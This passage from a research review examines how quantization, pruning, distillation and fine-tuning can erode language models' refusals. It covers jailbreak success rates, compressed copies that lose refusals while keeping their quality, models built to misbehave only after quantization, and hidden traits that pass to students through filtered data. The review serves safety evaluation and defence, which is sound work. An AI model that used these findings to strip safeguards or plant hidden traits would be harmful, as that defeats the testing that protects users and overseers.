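The AWQ results are harder to dismiss, because AWQ involves no fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues tested Llama 2 with an attack that varies how the model samples its words. Under the same setting, harmful requests succeeded 25.1% of the time against the uncompressed model, 39.1% against the 8-bit copy and 42.4% against the 4-bit AWQ copy. These rates shouldn't be compared with the 0.3% baseline, which was measured without this attack.

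The 14-point rise is the strongest evidence here against treating an 8-bit copy as equivalent to the original. Oddly, though, the 8-bit copy did almost as badly as the 4-bit one, so something else in the setup may have differed between the original and the copies. The result also comes from Llama 2, a 2023 model.

### Copies that keep their quality and lose their refusals

People who compress a model usually check that it still writes well and answers questions correctly. Kadadekar wanted to know whether passing such a check is enough to skip the safety tests. He looked for what he called hidden-danger copies, whose quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved while their refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Nine copies met this definition and a tenth came close. Seven of the nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits:

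| Model | Method | Change in quality score | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

The quality score, BERTScore, measures how closely an answer matches a reference answer in meaning. Kadadekar compared it and two other quality measures with a range of safety measures. In all 36 pairings, better quality went with better safety in some models and worse safety in others. So a developer couldn't have used any of these quality scores as a general substitute for a safety test.

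Rounding alone may not have caused the largest losses. Compressing a model shouldn't normally improve its answers by 8 points, so something else may have changed too. Kadadekar ran the GGUF copies with one program and the AWQ and GPTQ copies with others, and programs can differ in how they present a prompt to the model. Whatever the cause, someone who downloaded one of these copies and ran it the same way would have a model that seldom refuses.

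The six GGUF copies at about 4 bits (Q4_K_M) did much better than the other 4-bit copies. None was a hidden danger, although Kadadekar rejected one after his full set of safety checks. The number of bits alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a copy is safe.

A second large study, *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026), found more reassuring results. It tested nine models at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ. It also varied the temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, and used six automatic judges to grade about 322,000 answers. At 4 bits, attacks succeeded no more often than before quantization for seven of the nine models. The clearest failure was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest of the nine, where the success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

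Temperature was a larger problem than compression. At the highest temperature, a measure of how often a model's decision changed between attempts reached 53.0% for vulnerable models, even where the average success rate changed only modestly. The combined effect of compression and high temperature was mostly smaller than the sum of their separate effects, although Prasad and Pal had suspected that each might make the other worse.

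These studies disagree sharply about AWQ, and Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) partly explain why in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*. They built a harder test set, OpenSafetyMini, from 1,067 difficult questions in XSafety, an existing safety benchmark. They then measured the share of safe answers from two models quantized with several 4-bit methods.

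| Compression | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (16 bits) | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QuIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK was the safest method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Llama also gave a larger share of safe answers at 2 bits with AQLM (89.0%) than at 4 bits with QuIP#. The study has since grown to 66 quantized variants and, according to Kaya, still finds no method that is consistently safest. A method's good result on one model is therefore weak evidence that it will be safe on another.

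The measured loss in safety also depended on the difficulty of the questions. The AWQ copy of Llama lost 3.6 points on OpenSafetyMini but only 0.6 on XSafety, which is easier. A developer who used XSafety alone could have concluded that AWQ had done no harm.

### Why the same compression pushes models in opposite directions

Kaya's November 2026 study gives the best explanation so far of why audits disagree. It compared three models with 3 to 4 billion weights each to their 4-bit copies in two situations. In the first, the model received a harmful request and the opening words of a compliant reply, which it then continued. Those words came from a copy of the same model altered not to refuse. In the second, the model received a jailbreak prompt and wrote the reply from the beginning.

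| Change in harmful or compliant replies at 4 bits, in percentage points | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply already begun | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompt | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 are statistically significant. Compression made Qwen2.5 easier to push into harmful content once a reply had begun, and it made Llama comply with fewer jailbreaks. But Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 points, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm.

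To test whether any disturbance of this size would have had the same effect, Kaya calculated the exact rounding error of each weight and built models with fake errors of the same size, using either the real errors in shuffled order or random noise. Six such models averaged a shift of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5 and −1.1 for Llama, far smaller than the shifts in the real copies. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the estimated direction of the effect, though neither reversed result was significant alone. With the errors halved, Llama was still 5.8 points less compliant, even though its predictions on ordinary text had hardly changed.

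The direction of the change therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding errors. Different programs round differently, so two careful people can compress the same model to 4 bits and get opposite results. AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5 but not the one in Llama, and Q4_K_M produced neither. Q4_K_M has now done well in two studies, but Kaya found nothing that predicts which compressed copies will change and recommends testing each one against its original.

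Researchers have proposed several other reasons why refusals might change while general ability holds up. One concerns close decisions. If *m* is the margin by which a model prefers refusing to complying, and compression adds a small error *η*, the new margin is

*m*′ = *m* + *η*

A model that strongly favors refusing will still refuse after quantization, but one that was almost undecided may comply instead. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents and finds that compression mainly amplifies failures a model already has, such as inventing tools that don't exist. SmolLM3's result fits this account. Prasad and Pal found the clearest damage in the model that was already the easiest to attack.

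Another possible explanation, from Ferrara (2026) in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, is that people choose the calibration data used in compression to protect a model's abilities, and the data contain no information about avoiding bias. The concern is reasonable, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Kaya's two shifts appeared with plain rounding, which uses no calibration data.

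| Proposed reason | Evidence | How far it is demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern of rounding errors pushes refusals in one direction | Kaya's fake errors of the same size had little average effect | Demonstrated for two small models |
| Close decisions switch | Even 8-bit copies changed the label on 3–10% of Kaya's prompts | Switching is demonstrated, but it doesn't explain the direction |
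| Parts of the network involved in safety suffer more error | Kadadekar measured 1.39 times as much error in them | The extra error is demonstrated, but it was no greater in the dangerous copies |
| Compression disturbs the internal signal that controls refusal | Kaya found the expected movement, but also in copies that behaved normally | Not demonstrated as a cause |
| Calibration protects ability and ignores safety | Ferrara's account of how people choose the data | Plausible, and unnecessary for Kaya's shifts |

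Some disagreement also comes from how replies are judged. Kaya's automatic judge found harmful content in 21.1% of Qwen2.5's replies, compared with 38.3% by human labels. The gap arose largely because many replies reached the length limit just as they began to comply. The estimated effect of compression was 6.2 points with the automatic judge and 19.4 with the human labels, but the second estimate is very uncertain (from 6.0 to 33.4) and Kaya was the only labeler.

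Using a crude judge can be worse. On one of Kadadekar's copies, counting refusals by keyword gave a refusal rate that differed from an AI judge's by 65 percentage points. But a second AI judge put all ten of his worst copies in the same categories as the first.

### Bias that refusal tests don't measure

A quantized copy can pass every refusal test and still be biased. Rath and Maliakkal found that models guessed more often at 3 bits than at 16 bits when they lacked the information to answer. The share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%, and the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%.

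The paper argues that standard measures miss this damage, and compares it with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Its results support a weaker version of the claim, that perplexity is a poor guide to which model has suffered most. At 3 bits, perplexity rose by between 10% and 83%, which anyone checking it would notice. But Qwen's perplexity rose by 27.5%, and it began giving stereotyped answers to 6.0% of the questions it had previously answered without bias. Mistral's perplexity rose by only 10.2%, yet it began giving stereotyped answers to 17.7% of such questions.

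Results on those questions also overstate the net change. Rath and Maliakkal selected questions that drew no stereotyped answers in five attempts at full precision, so the answers could only get worse. Answers to some other questions became less stereotyped. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that individual answers flip while averages stay level.

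*QuantiBias* (2026), the benchmark behind Ferrara's article, shows how much the results depend on the form of the question. The compressed models still refused harmful requests, answered harmless ones and picked the unbiased option in multiple-choice tests. But about a quarter of their answers to open questions, asked in eight languages, contained unprompted stereotypes. One of Ferrara's questions came from a landlord whose late-paying tenants included students and middle-aged people, and it did not ask for a generalization about either group.

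It is less clear that compression caused the stereotypes. The rate ranged only from about 24% to 27% across the levels of compression, and whether it rose depended on the judge. Much of this bias may well have predated compression, so the result is stronger evidence of the weakness of multiple-choice tests than of any effect of quantization. Asking the models to reason first roughly halved the stereotyping in some model families and had no effect in others.

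The effect of quantization also varies among other kinds of bias. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, by Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, found across 13 benchmarks that quantization can reduce toxic language, has no significant effect on sentiment, and slightly increases some other forms of bias.

### Can a developer repair the copy, or test fewer of them?

Chen and colleagues designed Q-resafe to restore the safety of a compressed copy of a model. They give the original and the copy the same prompts, label the original's answer as the better one, and train the copy to prefer it. To protect the copy's other abilities, they update only the weights that score as most important for safety.

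After 4-bit copies of Llama 2 were trained on harmless data, harmful requests succeeded 16.9% of the time against the copy made with LLM-QAT, a form of quantization-aware training, and 42.3% against the copy made with QLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The Q-resafe repair cut both rates to about 2%. Direct preference optimization, an established method, did just as well, so Q-resafe's main advantage is speed. It took 1.2 hours of GPU time for the LLM-QAT copy, compared with 9.6 for direct preference optimization.

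The repair worked well only when Chen and colleagues updated at least 60% of the weights. When they updated only 20%, the success rate was still 13.9%. At 2 bits, the rate was 12.4% even after the repair. When the data used in compression included harmful examples, the repaired Llama copies remained more than 13 points worse than the original.

For AWQ, Chen and colleagues kept the most important weights at 16 bits and compressed the rest. This brought the copy's results close to the original's. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) uses the same idea. Keeping more weights at full precision reduces the memory that compression saves.

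A developer with dozens of copies might prefer to find the dangerous ones first. Kadadekar noticed that when a copy starts to lose its refusals, the remaining ones become longer and begin in more varied ways. He turned this into a score, the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI), which combines four changes relative to the original: how often the most common opening appears, how many different openings there are, how evenly they are spread, and how long the refusals run. Each change is scaled to between 0 and 1 and multiplied by a weight reflecting how closely it tracked the loss of refusals:

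RTSI = *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + *w*₃*φ*₃ + *w*₄*φ*₄

Kadadekar treats a score below 0.10 as low risk. This threshold put 23 of his 45 compressed copies in the low-risk group and sent the other 22, including all ten hidden or nearly hidden dangers, for full safety tests. The worst case, Llama 3.2 1B with GPTQ, scored 0.43.

These results probably overstate how well the index works, because Kadadekar chose its features and cutoff using the same copies he tested it on. He got the same result when he recalculated the weights with each copy left out in turn, but ten dangerous cases are too few to establish a reliable detection rate. One feature alone, the number of different openings, caught nine of the ten.

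The index also saves less work than it appears to. To calculate it, a developer must ask the copy a set of harmful questions and collect its refusals, so it makes sense to grade the answers as well. The index could still help developers decide which copies need a longer investigation.

### What about large hosted models?

Most of this evidence comes from models with 8 billion weights or fewer, which are far smaller than the leading hosted models. QuantiBias includes two larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and quantization did not lower their refusal test scores much either.

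*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* examined more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints and found that larger models lose less general ability, while models trained on more text lose more. A flagship is both large and heavily trained, so these findings give mixed guidance on how much ability it would lose. Kaya's results also show that a small loss of general ability doesn't guarantee a small change in refusals.

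Quantization's effect on general ability may be more predictable across methods than its effect on safety. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models of 7 to 70 billion weights and found that different methods at 3 and 4 bits tend to fail on the same inputs, with an average correlation of 0.82. In the safety studies, results often differed between methods.

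Hosted models also differ from the small models studied in more than size, because their developers can use quantization-aware training, test the compressed version before release and put filters around it. The studies therefore can't show how often compression makes a hosted model less safe, but they are evidence that developers should check, particularly at 4 bits.

Someone can also deliberately build an open-weight model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after it is quantized, so the quantized copy may be unsafe even if the original passes its safety tests.

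### Which precision did the developer test?

Ferrara wants every safety evaluation to state the precision of the model tested. Some developers of open-weight models already do something close to this. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, to run with most of their weights in the 4-bit format MXFP4. OpenAI said in its release notes that it ran all its evaluations in that format. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported its benchmark results for Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, at the 4-bit precision of the published weights.

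Anyone who downloads an open model can check the precision of its weights. Customers of a hosted model can't inspect the weights, so they depend on the company to tell them which precision it tested, which one it serves and whether either has changed. Companies that host another developer's open model may serve it at a lower precision than the developer tested.

A developer should state the compression method and the software as well as the number of bits. In the cases Ferrara examined, the usual labels understated the amount of compression by a factor of 3 to 14. Kaya's plain 4-bit and AWQ copies of Llama both used 4.50 bits per weight, but only the plain copy became significantly less compliant with jailbreaks. For open weights, the developer could also publish a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, so that users can confirm they have the copy that was tested.

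## Do pruning and distillation preserve safety?

Pruning deletes some of a model's weights, while quantization keeps them all. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A pruned model is made from one that has already had safety training, and testers want to know how much of that training's effect remains. A distilled student hasn't gone through the teacher's safety training, so it will refuse a dangerous request only if it learned to from the teacher's outputs, its own earlier training, or safety training added afterwards.

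In small open models, moderate pruning usually reduces refusals of harmful requests somewhat, though by less than the loss of reasoning ability would suggest. Safety varies much more among distilled models, and a teacher model's good safety results are weak evidence that any of its students is safe.

### How pruning works

Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so a model at 50% sparsity has had half of its weights set to zero. The simplest sensible rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. A popular alternative called Wanda also considers the size of the signal that usually reaches each weight, which it measures by running sample text through the model. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, give its measure of importance as

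importance = |weight| × size of the incoming signal

Wanda gives a weight of 0.50 with a signal of 1 a score of 0.50, and a weight of 0.10 with a signal of 20 a score of 2.0. It would therefore remove the 0.50 weight, while magnitude pruning would remove the 0.10 weight. Another method, SparseGPT, also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for those it removes.

All three methods can remove single weights anywhere in the network, but the removed weights are stored as zeros, which still take up space. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) reports that a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with half its weights removed was as large as the original (about 15 gigabytes) and only 2% faster. A stricter pattern, called 2:4 because it zeroes two weights in every group of four, made the model about 70% faster on suitable chips.

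To make a model much smaller, a developer has to remove whole structures, such as layers, and usually combines this pruning with distillation. Nvidia used both to make its two Minitron versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with fewer layers and one with narrower layers. Most safety experiments on pruning alone study a kind that leaves whole structures in place and so saves users little.

### How many refusals does a pruned model lose?

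Von Rad and colleagues compared seven compression methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives the share of the original's score that each compressed model kept. The last column covers plainly harmful requests, on which the uncompressed models scored 87.0% and 91.0%.

| Model and method | Knowledge | Reasoning | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 4-bit AWQ | 100% | 87% | 100% |
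| Llama, Wanda at 50% | 84% | 40% | 90% |
| Llama, SparseGPT at 50% | 86% | 48% | 92% |
| Llama, Wanda 2:4 | 61% | 31% | 68% |
| Llama, Minitron with fewer layers | 92% | 47% | 41% |
| Llama, Minitron with narrower layers | 95% | 61% | 41% |
| Qwen, Wanda at 50% | 90% | 79% | 94% |
| Qwen, Wanda 2:4 | 83% | 51% | 92% |
| Qwen, Low-Rank Clone (distilled) | 92% | 57% | 89% |

Pruning reduced refusals more than 4-bit quantization did, and the 2:4 pattern was especially damaging to Llama. The small differences are weak evidence. Several numbers, including Llama's starting score, appear in the results for both harmful requests and jailbreaks, which may be a copying error.

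*UNICOMP*'s main safety finding is that safety doesn't follow performance, with a correlation of −0.04 between the two across 17 compressed models. But the safety score averages three tests, and the jailbreak test is unreliable because people who checked 13 of its automatic judge's decisions agreed with only 8. Another test rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous, so a model can improve its score by refusing less. The Minitron model with fewer layers kept 86% of its overall safety score despite losing more than half its refusals.

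On harmful requests alone, where people agreed with the judge in all 13 cases they checked, the correlation with performance is about 0.83, so models that lost more ability generally lost more refusals too. The Minitron models are a clear exception if ability is measured only by knowledge. Both kept more than 90% of their knowledge, so a developer who ran only a knowledge test would not have noticed the lost refusals.

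### Pruning and 4-bit quantization compared

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, gave the same 100 harmful prompts to six models, testing each model in its original form, quantized to 8 bits and to 4 bits, and pruned by magnitude to 10% and to 20% sparsity. The table shows how many prompts the original refused but the compressed copy did not.

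| Refusals lost, out of 100 prompts | 8 bits | 4 bits | 10% pruned | 20% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| **All six, refusals lost** | 19 | 34 | 28 | 44 |
| **All six, refusals gained** | 24 | 46 | 35 | 40 |

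Three models lost more refusals when 20% of their weights were pruned than when they were quantized to 4 bits, one lost the same number and two lost fewer. Most of these differences are only a few prompts, too small to show which method is safer for a particular model. But quantization saves much more space. In von Rad and colleagues' tests, a 4-bit copy took up little more than a third of the original's space, whereas setting a scattered 20% of the weights to zero saves none unless the software stores them in a special way.

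Li and colleagues' results make it hard to accept their conclusion that compression systematically degrades a model's guardrails. The results are better evidence that compression makes refusals unpredictable. The last row of the table, calculated from their counts of prompts that changed outcome in either direction, shows that the six models together lost more refusals than they gained only at 20% pruning, and by just 4 in 600. Some of the changes may also not be real, because the program that detected refusals looked for words such as "illegal" and "dangerous", so it would have counted a helpful answer with a warning as a refusal.

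They also suggest that larger models resist damage better. That held for the two Llama models, but Mistral 7B lost more refusals than the much smaller Gemma 2 2B in every setting. Size did help preserve reasoning in von Rad and colleagues' tests. After Wanda removed half the weights, the 70-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 kept 92% of its score on school mathematics, while the 8-billion-weight one kept 65%. These scores don't measure whether refusals in large models hold up as well.

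### Stereotypes after pruning

Pruning can also make a model more biased. Rath and Maliakkal pruned three models at four levels of sparsity and asked each question from their quantization study five times. The right answer to these questions is always "unknown". The table shows how many questions got no stereotyped answers from the original model but at least one after it was pruned with Wanda.

| Model | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
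|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 58.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 6.7% | 41.1% | 55.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.1% | 6.0% | 7.9% | 47.8% |

The high figures at 70% sparsity partly reflect models that had stopped working. A model that picked one of the three possible answers at random would give at least one stereotyped answer in five attempts on about 87% of the questions (1 − (2/3)⁵). At 70% sparsity, Gemma chose the stereotyped answer 33.2% of the time and "unknown" 33.7% of the time, almost exactly what random guessing would produce. Its perplexity had also risen more than sevenfold, so anyone who checked it would have noticed the damage.

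Mistral at 50% sparsity is more worrying. It chose stereotyped answers 51.9% of the time, up from 28.2% and well above the one-third expected from guessing, yet its perplexity rose by only 3.5%. Rath and Maliakkal call this the "Smart Pruning Paradox", meaning that a method that protects a model's language can hide damage to its fairness. At the same sparsity, though, Gemma and Phi chose stereotyped answers about as often as before, while their perplexity rose by 47% and 28%. The paradox is a real danger, but they demonstrated it in only one of three models, which isn't enough to make it a general rule about Wanda.

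### Does safety fail before other abilities?

If models always lost their abilities in the same order, a developer could use cheap tests of the fragile ones to learn whether safety was still intact. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, looked for such an order in eight models. They damaged the models in seven ways, including pruning, quantization and random noise, and measured 16 abilities as the damage grew. Their model of the losses is

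share of an ability left ≈ e^(−*n* × *h*)

where *h* is the strength of the damage and *n* is the fragility of the ability. With *h* at 0.5, an ability with a fragility of 0.5 keeps about 78% of its score and one with a fragility of 2 keeps about 37%.

Models lost abilities in much the same order whatever caused the damage. Within a model, the order under compression had a median correlation of 0.875 with the order under random damage. Abilities lasted longer when the undamaged model strongly favored the right answer over the alternatives, when the answer was familiar, and when the model had to choose an answer rather than write one.

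None of the 16 tasks involved refusing a harmful request, and their order held only for short answers. Longer tasks such as writing code often changed places in the order, and with GPTQ quantization the order in one model didn't predict the order in another. The results therefore don't establish that a firmly held refusal will outlast a hesitant one, the pattern suggested by the account of close decisions under quantization.

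Von Rad and colleagues' results allow a more direct comparison. After 2:4 pruning with Wanda, Llama scored 27.6% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing earns 25%. It kept about 7% of its original advantage over guessing, 6% of its score on school mathematics and 68% of its refusals, so refusals declined least by these measures. But a model too damaged to explain how to make a weapon can't give a harmful answer, and an automatic judge may count its nonsense as safe.

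Other compressed models show the opposite order. The Minitron models and several of the 4-bit copies that Kadadekar tested lost refusals while keeping their knowledge, so a developer can't count on either order.

### What a student learns from its teacher

In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student trains on them as if they were ordinary text. In a richer form, the student also learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next word. Suppose that a teacher faced with a dangerous request would begin its reply with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time. A student that trains on a single answer sees one of these words, while a student that trains on probabilities sees how strongly the teacher prefers one to the other. Training then reduces a measure of the difference between the two models, such as

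*D* = Σ *p*(student) × log [*p*(student) / *p*(teacher)]

The sum runs over all possible next words, and *D* is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for it.

With either method, the student learns from the teacher's refusals only if the training text includes requests that the teacher refuses. A developer distilling a model's mathematical ability may use only mathematics problems, so the student could finish training without any example of how the teacher responds to a request for a bomb recipe.

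This may help explain the difference between the distilled models in von Rad and colleagues' tests. Low-Rank Clone, which compresses the teacher's weights and distills at the same time, kept 89% of Qwen's refusals. The Minitron models kept 41% of Llama's, although Nvidia used about ten times as much text. If Nvidia distilled them from a version of Llama without safety training, they would never have learned to refuse, and it would be wrong to blame the pruning. The two Minitron models also handled private information worse than Llama, scoring 33 and 35 compared with Llama's 76.

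### The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's six distilled models are the best-known test of whether a student model inherits its teacher's safety, because each has a clear teacher (R1) and a clear starting model. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) lists an instruction-tuned Qwen or Llama model as the starting point for each. If the list is right, all six had some safety training before distillation, and learning from R1's answers could have strengthened or weakened its effects.

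To find out which, a tester would give the same harmful requests to the starting model, the student and R1. If the student were less safe than its starting model, it would have lost some of its safety in distillation, and comparing it with R1 would help show whether it had picked up the teacher's behavior.

In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) ran 1,260 automatically generated tests on a "70b version" of DeepSeek-R1 and on OpenAI's o3-mini, and found unsafe responses in 12% and 1.2% of cases, respectively. R1 itself has 671 billion weights, so the version they tested was presumably the student made from Llama 3.3 70B, though readers could easily mistake the result for a test of R1. The tenfold gap is a good reason to prefer o3-mini where safety matters. But it doesn't show whether distillation made Llama less safe, because o3-mini is neither the student's teacher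 nor its starting model.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up a teacher's bad habits even after a developer tries to remove every trace of them from the training data, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output containing anything other than numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student, which had started as the same model as the teacher, then named that animal as its favorite far more often. According to *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), the original work also covered misaligned behavior as a trait, and computer code and written reasoning as training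 data.

Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the animal result and extended it to preferences for people. About 78% of one Qwen student's answers about politicians named Donald Trump, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on numbers from an ordinary teacher. Qwen also became less likely to decline questions about politicians, so the training had weakened a restriction as well as creating a preference. A simple classifier trained to tell one teacher's numbers from ordinary ones did barely better than chance, so inspecting the data this way would not have exposed the problem.

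The effect was weaker in Gemma than in Qwen, and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Some Qwen students even became less likely to name the animal their teacher favored.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that traits passed to students trained with LoRA but not to students whose weights were all free to change. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Later experiments contradict the claim in their title. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, confirmed that the training method matters a great deal. With the same 25,800 number lists, a student trained with the smallest LoRA add-on named cats as its favorite 87% of the time, while a fully trained student did so 3% of the time. But full training also passed on the trait when they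 used far more data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found subliminal learning in a fully trained small model.

The more important limit for anyone deciding whether to apply a teacher's result to its student is how closely the two models must be related. Cloud and colleagues concluded that both had to start from the same base model. Tang and colleagues tested this with small models whose training histories are public, varying one shared feature at a time.

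| What the teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initial random weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not the initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither of these | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same family, but different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
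| Different families | 14% | 2.5 |

The rise is in the probability that a student names the teacher's favorite animal, compared with control students trained on numbers from an unaltered teacher. The effect does not strictly require a shared base model, but it is many times stronger with one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a plausible reason, which is that a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal signals, and that direction is better at helping to predict the model's own random-looking output than another model's.

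Based on this evidence, hidden traits should pass only weakly from R1 to students built on Qwen or Llama. They are a greater concern when the student starts from the teacher's own weights, as happens when a developer trains a new version of a model on text from an older version, or prunes a model and then distills the original into the pruned model.

Ordinary answers can pass on more of a teacher model's traits than lists of numbers can. Feng and colleagues describe a related effect, phantom transfer, in which a teacher with a hidden preference answers everyday questions, a filter removes every answer that mentions the preference, and a student is trained on the rest. The student can still pick up the preference, even if it belongs to a different model family, probably because the remaining text keeps faint traces that people and AI judges can often find by reading closely. Most distillation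 uses this kind of text, so using a different base model for the student doesn't guarantee that it won't pick up the teacher's habits.

### Can a developer distill safety on purpose?

If unwanted traits can pass from teacher to student, wanted ones can too. A developer can include harmful requests and the teacher's refusals in the student's training data, or give the student separate safety training afterwards. The Chinese-language DeepSeek study produced safety-enhanced versions of both R1 and its distilled models, because improving R1 does not change students that people have already downloaded.

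In the best measured success, Chen and colleagues repaired quantized copies by training each one to prefer the original's answers. This was an easy case because each student was a compressed version of its teacher and only had to recover something it had once learned, whereas a small model from another family would have to learn it from the beginning.

Experiments by Tang and colleagues give some reason to hope that distillation can preserve safety without requiring many different texts. In on-policy distillation, a few hundred texts, each used many times, passed on about 90% as much of an animal preference as 20,000 texts did. However, learning to refuse the full variety of dangerous requests is much harder than learning a preference for bears, and the models had only 160 million weights.

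They also found that a teacher's own score doesn't fully determine what it passes on. They gave teachers a preference by training them on documents that expressed it. Putting the preference at the beginning of each document instead of the end left the teachers about equally biased but made their students much less biased. If safety training works similarly, two teachers with the same refusal rate could produce students with quite different refusal rates.

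### What can a tester of the teacher conclude?

A teacher's bad test results are more useful for judging its students than its good ones. If a teacher deceives users or gives dangerous advice, the developer should expect some of that behavior in its students, especially those that share its base model, and shouldn't rely on filtering the training data to remove it. If the teacher behaves well, a student may still behave badly because its training text lacked examples of what to do.

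Showing that a teacher model lacks a dangerous capability doesn't establish that its student lacks it too. The student starts with what its own base model knows and adds what it learns from the teacher. DeepSeek's Llama students, for example, may know things about biology that R1 doesn't. The usual argument, that a weaker model will lack any dangerous capability the flagship lacks, can still work, but the tester first has to show that the student is weaker in the area concerned. Test results for the student's base model would help, and they often already exist.

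Test results for a hosted teacher model's safeguards don't apply to a student model that someone runs on their own computer, because distillation doesn't copy the teacher's filters and monitors.

The student therefore needs its own tests of behavior, and the tester should vary the standing instructions that come before each question. In one experiment by Nief and colleagues, a student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% when given none. A tester who left the instructions out could easily have concluded that almost nothing had passed from the teacher.

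## Does fine-tuning undo safety training, and who checks the result?

Fine-tuning gives a model more training, which may weaken the safety training it has already had. Experiments since 2023 show that fine-tuning on a small amount of ordinary, harmless data can make a model comply with many requests it used to refuse. The damage depends on the data, the method and, partly, luck, so a safety test of the original model is weak evidence of how the fine-tuned version will behave.

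### Full fine-tuning and adapters

In full fine-tuning, every weight can change. LoRA is cheaper because it trains only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. If *W* is one table of weights in the network, the adapter is the product of two much thinner tables, *B* and *A*:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Suppose *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the adapter contains 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. People can share an adapter as a small separate file or merge it into the original weights.

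Both methods change the numbers to make the answers in the training data more probable. If none of those answers is a refusal, every example trains the model to start helping right away, and nothing rewards it for continuing to refuse.

### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models: GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service, and Meta's Llama 2 7B directly. They gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst rating before and after fine-tuning.

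| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that encourage obedience, none openly harmful (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a general set of instructions and helpful answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a similar set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

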